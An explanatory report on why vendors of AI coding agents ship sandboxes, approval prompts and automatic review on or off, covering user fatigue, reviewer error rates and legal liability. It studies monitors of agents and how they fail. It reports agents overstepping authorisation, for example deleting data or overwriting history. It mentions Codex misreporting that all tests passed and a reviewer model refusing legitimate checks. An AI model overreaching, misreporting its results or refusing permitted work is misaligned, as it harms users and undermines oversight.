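F is the business a vendor loses when a protection slows users down or stops a task. New products compete for attention at launch, often through benchmarks that score completed tasks. An agent that stops to ask permission, or cannot download a missing package, will tend to score worse. If the benchmark counts only finished tasks, avoiding an accident doesn't raise the score, so turning on a strict protection can make the product look less capable.

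### Security sold as an extra

Some vendors also leave a protection out of the basic product because they can charge for it. Anderson compares this kind of pricing to a railway practice that the French economist Jules Dupuit described in 1849. Some companies ran third-class carriages without roofs, even though roofs would have cost little, which gave passengers who could afford second class a reason to pay for it. Software companies do something similar when they sell the same program at several prices and disable features in the cheaper versions.

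Many software companies, for example, include single sign-on only in their expensive business plans, a practice critics call the "SSO tax". Single sign-on lets employees use one company account to log in to many products, so the employer can enforce strong login rules in one place and cut off access when someone leaves. Large organisations usually need it and can afford it, so it is a convenient way to separate them from smaller customers. A small company may face a similar risk from stolen passwords but have to go without.

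When a vendor charges extra for detailed audit logs, customers who don't pay may be unable to detect an attack. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key and exploited a failure in Microsoft's security to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. The department noticed because it paid for a premium Microsoft cloud plan whose logs recorded access to individual emails. Customers on the standard plan did not have those records, so they could not have discovered the intrusion in the same way.

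In July 2023, soon after the breach became public, Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers access to these logs at no extra charge. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Collecting and storing logs costs money, but the speed of the decision suggests that pricing was a large part of why standard customers hadn't had access before.

Selling a protection separately makes a vendor less willing to include it for everyone. In the invented example, if one customer in 20 would pay $200 a year for the protection as an add-on, including it for free would cost the vendor another $10 per customer in lost sales. That would raise the break-even share of losses from 12% to 14%.

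Price is a weaker explanation for coding agents than for business software. When a coding agent's sandbox is off, the reason seems to be more often friction or support. Anthropic stopped charging individual subscribers for automatic review before it stopped charging Enterprise customers, the reverse of the usual pattern for a premium feature.

### When strong defaults pay, and when "off" is reasonable

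Vendors can also make money from strong defaults, partly through a better reputation. Telang and Wattal, in *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, found that a software vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a vulnerability became public, which is $60 million for a company worth $10 billion. However, investors may react less to a weak default, because the vendor can document it openly and argue that the customer chose not to change it.

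Security also matters to large buyers. In a survey Gore cites, 62% of organisations named security and risk as a barrier to using agents more widely, making it the most common barrier. Mahmood, writing for a think tank that wants faster adoption, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation sees the same concerns holding back federal agencies. These buyers give vendors a reason to invest in security, but not necessarily to turn protections on by default. A large organisation usually has administrators who can configure an agent, so it may care more about which controls are available than about their default settings.

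Vendors are also influenced by what enterprise buyers can check. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard for five of the 30 agents, but twice as many had no documented AI safety framework. Compliance standards such as SOC 2 let a vendor show buyers that an outside auditor has examined its security controls. That is useful, but buyers can't learn from it whether the agent runs in a sandbox by default.

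Perhaps the strongest commercial argument for turning protections on is that some of them let agents work longer without supervision. Anthropic reports that people who use automatic review on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The feature was opt-in at the time, so some of the difference may be because more active users chose it. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro uses automatic review to run research agents overnight, which would be impractical if someone had to answer every prompt. Another customer, Gusto, adopted it because approval prompts were leading engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

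Vendors also have good reasons to leave a protection off, mainly because customers differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident would cost nine out of ten customers $500 and the tenth $500,000. A protection that reduces the yearly chance of an incident by 0.01 saves each of the nine an average of $5 a year and the tenth $5,000. The average saving across all customers is about $505, far more than the $60 cost, but nine in ten customers would pay $60 to save $5. Leaving the protection off by default would be better if the high-risk customers reliably turned it on. Setting different defaults for the two groups would be better still if the vendor could tell them apart.

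Administrators may also need time to prepare, which was Anthropic's reason for changing the default later for Enterprise customers. An organisation with its own approval process might reasonably object if a vendor suddenly replaced it.

A vendor may also leave a protection off because it isn't ready. Gore tested tools that filter malicious content before it reaches the model, but left them out of his agent because they were immature and added too much overhead. Turning on such a filter for everyone could block legitimate work and lead users to disable other protections too. This is a good reason to wait, but it becomes less convincing the longer a vendor recommends a protection for serious work while leaving it off by default.

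The defaults of Claude Code and Codex fit the formula fairly well. Claude Code's automatic review and Codex's sandbox both make many approval prompts unnecessary, so each company turned on a protection that also reduces interruptions. If a protection only adds interruptions, the vendor's incentive to turn it on has to come from R or from bearing a larger share of the losses.

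## How much do the protections get in the way, and what do users do then?

A protection that is on when a product ships can be ineffective a few weeks later, because users turn off or learn to ignore whatever keeps interrupting them. The fullest record of this comes from Claude Code. In August 2026, shortly before replacing most approval prompts with automatic review, Anthropic reported that users had approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for a task.

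The 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and someone who read every one closely might approve nearly as many. The comparison with plans suggests they may have been careless, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring to do the job another way.

Settings files are stronger evidence that users loosen the protections. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. For 5% of users, the rule covered any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for a language interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. Almost none of the users with hand-written rules, therefore, had only narrow ones. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five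 weeks. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures are from before the default changed. Automatic review ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is on, but the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches back to prompts.

### Approval fatigue

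When users answer many approval prompts, most of them for harmless actions, they pay less attention to each one. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, that share passes 40% by a user's 750th session, while the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate shift from checking each step to watching the overall work and stepping in when needed. That fairly describes how people supervise a long task whose mistakes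 show up slowly, but this kind of supervision helps much less when an agent deletes a database or leaks a key, because the damage is done before anyone can interrupt.

Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was highest for using the internet and connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%). Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

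*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more reassuring answers from interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 107 more about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, where attention matters most. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

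Both surveys used volunteers and relied on what people said about themselves, so they probably overstate how carefully people read.

Some approval prompts are also unclear even to users who read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent was acting without approval prompts. In 31, a prompt showed the command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often either situation leads to harm.

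### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

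The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while automatic review blocked 937 of them (89%). The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Automatic review allowed | 110 | 6 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The refusal rate for automatic review stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

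The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic paid for it and used it to justify a product decision. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are on their own machines. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the decline over time may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly reached more prompts.

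The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the rate of false alarms. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in real use, whether a command is a mistake often depends on what the user meant.

The developer Simon Willison, a frequent critic of AI-based defences against prompt injection, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

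People were considerably more alert in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

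That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the conditions made it easier to pay attention. There were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them concerned overreach, and each described the action in plain language. Participants may also have welcomed some of the extra help, since 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can usefully review a few requests they understand but are poor at reviewing a long series of commands.

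But showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them more careful. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, agrees with the experiment and comes closer to real use. Serious unrequested damage appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automatic review, and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined. However, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, a model graded them, and users may have chosen different modes for different work. Anthropic's systems may also flag sessions for different reasons in each mode. For example,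 if a blocked command is enough to flag a session, the total for automatic review would include many harmless sessions, making that mode appear safer than it is.

### False alarms and misses

An automatic reviewer can raise a false alarm, which blocks a harmless action, or miss a harmful action and let it through. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, as the figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) illustrate.

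Claude Code's reviewer worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no, without reasoning, and leaned towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage rechecked each action the first had blocked, this time reasoning before deciding, which reduced that rate to 0.4%. Over 200 harmless actions, the full system would cause an average of 0.8 wrongful stops, compared with 17 for the first stage alone.

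The second look also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic concluded that the reviewer was a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. When it made automatic review the default in August, it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

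False alarms do less damage than they might, because a block doesn't normally end the task. The agent learns why the reviewer refused and looks for another way to do it. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, and Anthropic says the blocks did not slow legitimate work.

Anthropic has improved the reviewer since March. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%.

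Independent researchers found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services, without fully specifying what it was allowed to touch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a third coding agent.

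| Test | Product | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff's real work, March 2026 | Claude Code | 17% of 52 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August 2026 | Claude Code | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | Claude Code | 81% | 31.9% of those the reviewer saw |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
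| Same | Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Same | Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, because the tasks are so different. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files within a certain range but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions in their test broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who had not written the request would also have had to guess the limit.

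When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8%, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's between 20% and 26%. False alarms fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also behaved better, attempting no unauthorised actions in 384 complete reruns with the limits stated. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. The samples are small and the reviewers inconsistent (three reviews of the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses), but that does not explain such a large improvement.

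This partly supports Wang and colleagues' argument that people must remain involved, because no model can work out a limit that only the user knows. But stating such limits in one sentence at the start of a task may be a better use of the user's attention than answering a prompt at every step.

It is hard to get people to commit to limits in advance. Yan asked a third group of participants to set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions until they were most likely to say yes. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about, so this group blocked less overreach than either of the others.

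### What a sandbox costs in use

A sandbox can remove most prompts without a second model, because the agent needs no permission for anything it does inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives this as a main reason for building one. Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts with Claude Code's sandbox on. Cursor reports that agents in its sandbox stop 40% less often than those outside it. Both figures come from vendors, and neither includes the time people spend getting a sandbox to work.

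Configuring a sandbox can take considerable time. In its March account, Anthropic called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Ordinary programming constantly needs both. A project may download packages during installation, run tests against a database on the same computer, or fetch data from a company server. Each of these can fail inside a sandbox until someone adds an exception, and the error message may not mention the sandbox.

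The software consultancy Scott Logic considers an operating-system sandbox relatively easy to adopt because developers can keep their existing setup. Containers isolate the agent more strongly, but developers have to adapt their tools to work inside them, which is straightforward for some projects but not reasonably feasible for others. Scott Logic found that sandboxing on Windows was much more experimental than on other systems and did not appear to work without extra effort. It was also surprised by some defaults, such as Claude Code's sandbox letting commands read files across the whole computer unless the user restricted it. Scott Logic's explanation is that such defaults reduce configuration and help agents complete tasks, which fits the vendor incentives described earlier.

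Anthropic ran into similar trouble with Cowork, its agent for general office work. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the whole product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent executes, so that the agent could still respond and help fix the problem. Corporate security teams also complained that the isolation kept out the software they use to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but it concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

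Each prompt takes a few seconds, while a sandbox may take an afternoon to set up and then very little time after that. A programmer with a broken build and a deadline can avoid either delay immediately by switching to bypass mode, which is probably one reason it is so popular.

Defences against prompt injection can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a strict system that controls how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

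Yang and colleagues measured false alarms on banking and workplace-chat tasks from the same test. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code blocked about 12% and 13% of legitimate actions, and the one in Codex blocked 0.7%. A blocked action is less serious than a failed task, because the agent may find another route. But false alarms can rise sharply when a reviewer fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action when it can't get a verdict. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model, the model refused to answer any that reached the second stage, and false alarms on these tasks rose from 23 of 224 actions to 134.

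Even protective instructions can make an agent perform worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, and it sometimes reported that every test passed when fewer than half of the hidden ones did. The file was not a defence against prompt injection, and this was the result for one agent with one set of rules, so it shows only that such a drop is possible.

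### Is it rational to click through?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. He pointed out that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, while the advice can at most prevent the harm to the few who would otherwise become victims.

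If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours recovering, the average loss is 0.1 hours, or 360 seconds, per user per year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than it could save, even if it works perfectly. Herley estimated that if every user spent one minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all losses from phishing. He also argued that practically all browser certificate warnings people saw were false alarms, so ignoring them was reasonable.

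The calculation for repeated login prompts also works for approval prompts. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day and needs five seconds to read each one properly. That takes a little over eight minutes a day, or about 33 hours in a 240-day working year. At $50 an hour, careful reading costs almost $1,700 a year. In the earlier invented example, the protection prevented an average of $500 in losses per customer each year. A programmer in that position would be right not to read every prompt, even if reading them prevented every loss.

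Users respond to warnings that are usually right. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's encryption certificate warnings. So people don't routinely ignore security messages, and a product that interrupts them rarely and with good reason may keep their attention.

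Herley's calculation also counts only users' own gains and losses. Part of the loss can fall on outsiders, so clicking through can be rational for the programmer but harmful overall. The calculation also relies on an average, and some users have much more to lose than others. The 33 hours could be worthwhile for someone with access to a production database.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.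 If users were weighing the trade-offs closely, those with more at stake should look harder, so these results make it hard to believe that clicking through is always a considered decision, though a correlation in a volunteer survey can't settle the matter.

Even so, 62% of developers in the same survey were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were limits on what an agent can reach, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.

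## Who pays when an unprotected agent does damage?

Suppose a programmer at a small firm starts a coding agent in bypass mode and asks it to delete old test records. The agent connects to the wrong database and deletes the firm's customer records instead. The latest usable backup is three months old. The firm spends $20,000 rebuilding the records and loses $30,000 in sales. Some customers also lose money because their orders never arrive.

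The firm will probably bear almost all of its $50,000 loss. The vendor's contract caps any payment at a small sum, US tort law seldom compensates a business for purely financial loss, and the EU's new rules on defective products don't cover business data. The vendor's share of the loss, s in the earlier formula, is therefore close to zero.

### What the contract leaves the vendor owing

Which contract applies depends on the account. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code when people use it through Free, Pro or Max plans. A programmer who uses her own Pro subscription at work is covered by those terms, even if the agent damages a database that belongs to her employer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the service does on the user's behalf, and warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". OpenAI's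 *Service terms* (2026) say of agentic features, "You are responsible for actions they take", and make users responsible for setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who turns on automatic execution of code assumes "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including data loss. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Cursor also made users bear all risks of using the model's suggestions.

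Businesses usually agree to different terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, both cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

| Terms | Most the vendor owes | Treatment of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excludes all damages as far as the law allows |
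| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Excludes indirect losses, including lost data and profits |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions |
| Cursor, without a separate company agreement | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | User assumes the risk once automatic execution is on |

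If the firm pays $100 a month, a 12-month cap limits the vendor's payment to $1,200, or 2.4% of the loss. In the earlier invented example, turning on the protection would pay for itself only if the vendor bore at least 12% of losses. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, a six-month cap comes to $120. Customers who try new features may be able to claim even less. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and Cursor accepts no liability for its beta services.

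These caps matter only if the firm has a valid claim. The vendors supply their agents "as is", with few promises about how they will behave. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. A customer might rely on such a promise if a documented protection failed to run, but not if the customer's own programmer had turned it off.

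Vendors have a reasonable argument for the caps. A company that charges $100 a month can't see how valuable each customer's databases are or whether anyone backs them up, and it would have to raise everyone's prices to insure them all. The customer can make backups cheaply. The argument is weaker for damage caused by defaults, which the vendor controls and can change for all its customers at once.

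OpenAI agrees to cover API and enterprise customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant safety feature. This promise would not cover a deleted database, but its exception applies equally to a customer who never found an opt-in feature and one who deliberately turned a feature off.

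Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. California law governs Anthropic's business terms for most customers outside Europe, and it does not let a company contract out of liability for wilful injury. Courts in many states also refuse to enforce limits that cover gross negligence. Shipping a documented but optional sandbox would be hard to classify as either.

The firm's clients never agreed to the caps, so they could sue the vendor under tort law, which covers wrongs outside a contract. The user might still have to pay some of the cost, because Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of the service. Its narrower business terms make customers cover claims about the data they supply and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

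### Negligence and failure to warn

To win a negligence claim, the firm or a client would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss from going without it.

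The protection in the earlier hypothetical example cost $60 and prevented an average of $500 in losses, so a vendor that left it off would fail Hand's test. Unlike the vendor's calculation, the test counts the whole loss, whoever bears it. If courts applied the test accurately and awarded full damages, the vendor would profit from turning on the protections that benefit society.

Bypass mode makes the firm's claim against the vendor much harder to win, because the vendor can point out that it supplied approval prompts and the programmer turned them off. In most states, the firm's own share of the fault would reduce the damages it could recover, and in some states could eliminate them. The clients' simplest claim is against the firm, which had promised to deliver their orders.

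A failure-to-warn claim depends on a foreseeable risk that the vendor did not adequately disclose. Vendors have prepared well for such claims. Codex's bypass option, for example, has the word "dangerously" in its name. A claim would be stronger if the user had good reason to think a protection was running, as could happen when an enabled sandbox fails open without a clear notice.

### The optional safety device

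A design-defect claim depends on whether the product was reasonably safe. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which has influenced many courts, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. New York courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and cost. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore listed factors including whether a safer design was available, whether it would have kept the product functional and reasonably priced, and whether the injured person could have avoided harm by taking care.

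But strict product liability applies only to products, and US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, according to Haykel (2025) in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose teenage son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, Tran (2026) expects such claims to become the dominant pattern in AI cases, partly because they avoid the strong legal protections for speech.

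The judge allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was defective, so Tran overstates the ruling by saying the court found a design defect. Plaintiffs should still be able to make the design-defect argument at least as easily against agents, since deleting a database looks even less like speech than a chatbot's conversation does.

An opt-in sandbox helps both sides in a design-defect case. The injured party can use it as evidence that a safer design existed and that the vendor could afford to supply it, points that might otherwise require expert evidence. The vendor can argue that an informed customer chose to leave the sandbox off.

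New York's highest court set a rule for this situation in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A reversing bus had hit a driver at a bus yard. Her employer had declined an optional back-up alarm because it was noisy and the neighbours might complain. The court held that a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety feature if three conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to two versions of the database example.

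| Condition | The programmer knowingly chose bypass mode | The firm had never heard of the opt-in sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the safety feature is available | Probably met | Not met |
| The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal uses | Probably met, for example on a disposable virtual machine | Arguable |
| The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks for its own use | Probably met if the programmer understood what the agent could reach | Hard to meet |

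A later case shows why the first condition matters. New York Appellate Digest (2021) describes a claim by a worker run over by a reversing truck. The claim survived after the worker's employer testified that he hadn't known a back-up alarm was available. The rule therefore gives agent vendors a reason to tell customers clearly about optional protections, but not necessarily to turn them on.

The rule can also defeat claims by people who had no say in the decision. In *Fasolas*, a tree entered the open cab of a small loader and killed the man who had rented it. The rental company had bought the loader for about $22,000 without an optional door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million, but the state's highest court ordered a new trial on the manufacturer's liability, because the rental company's informed decision could still excuse the manufacturer.

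Wilson Elser's *The NY Court of Appeals Addresses Optional Safety Equipment in Fasolas* (2019) sets out the opposing argument that the manufacturer knows more about the dangers and should not leave the choice of safety equipment to the buyer. Under the court's reasoning, an agent vendor could rely on a deployer's informed choice even when the deployer's clients bear the loss, which would leave the externality in place.

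These are injury cases about heavy machines, and courts in other states need not follow them. Agents also differ from these machines because a sandbox usually costs the customer nothing extra, so a vendor would have to justify leaving it off on grounds of friction or compatibility. A maker can be liable even when the user is careless. Haykel notes that in August 2025 a US jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, the first verdict of its kind, although the driver had taken his eyes off the road.

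### Why a deleted database is hard to sue over

The firm might not win a tort claim even if the agent was clearly defective. Under the economic-loss rule, people generally can't recover purely financial losses in negligence or product liability unless someone was injured or the product damaged other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that commercial buyers can protect themselves by negotiating a warranty. This argument fits a company buying turbines for a supertanker much better than a small firm that clicks "accept" on standard terms.

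The firm could argue that its records were property separate from the agent, so deleting them was property damage. Courts have disagreed about whether data count as property. If the argument worked, the firm might recover the cost of rebuilding the records and perhaps some of the lost sales, up to the contract's cap. The clients have a weaker case against the vendor because the agent damaged nothing they owned.

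If the agent had leaked the records, privacy and data-breach laws would also apply, and the clients would probably look first to the firm that held their data. The vendor might have an extra defence if an attacker had caused the leak through prompt injection. Tran reports that a White House framework published in March 2026 recommends that states not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". A vendor could argue that this covers an attacker who hijacks a customer's agent. But the framework is a proposal to Congress, and it would let states keep enforcing consumer-protection law. Tran also notes that the line between a bad design and a third party's conduct is unclear for generative AI.

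### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive removes several of these obstacles, but not for the firm in the example. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), it applies to products that vendors place on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the vendor's cloud, but exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the vendor was careless. Agents already on sale can also come under the new rules if the vendor substantially modifies them through an update, because the directive then treats the vendor as supplying a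 new product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The directive's example is a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A programmer answering her fiftieth approval prompt is in a very similar position. Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective, and if it does, an attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

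Vendors can't escape liability by adding warnings to an otherwise defective product, and they can't limit or exclude it by contract. Claimants also get help with evidence, such as a rule that courts must presume a product defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence it was obliged to hand over. These rules would make a dangerous default much harder to defend than in the US. A vendor could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect safety from a mode with "dangerously" in its name, or that the user's negligence contributed to the damage.

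However, only natural persons can claim, so the firm cannot. A sole trader could not claim for the customer records either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy violations on their own, though other laws may. If the agent had deleted the programmer's family photos from the same laptop, she might be able to claim for those, unless she could restore them at no cost. The strongest rules against a weak default therefore apply least to work, where people mostly use coding agents.

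A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the firm by making fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by companies. Under the European Commission's September 2022 draft, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A firm in the EU still has to rely on its contract and on national law.

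### Regulators and insurers

A regulator can challenge a default setting even if no single customer has proved a large loss. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

The FTC has used this power against default settings before. In 2011 it settled with FrostWire, whose Android file-sharing app was set to share users' existing photos and documents publicly as soon as they installed it. In 2016 it settled with the router maker ASUS over flaws that included the default setup option for one storage feature, which gave anyone on the internet access to the user's files. ASUS agreed to independent security audits for 20 years.

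Someone who installs an agent without realising its sandbox is off is in a similar position to those customers. A programmer who chooses bypass mode after a clear warning is not, because she could reasonably have avoided the harm.

The FTC has also begun to question AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. In 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Neither step means the FTC has found a violation.

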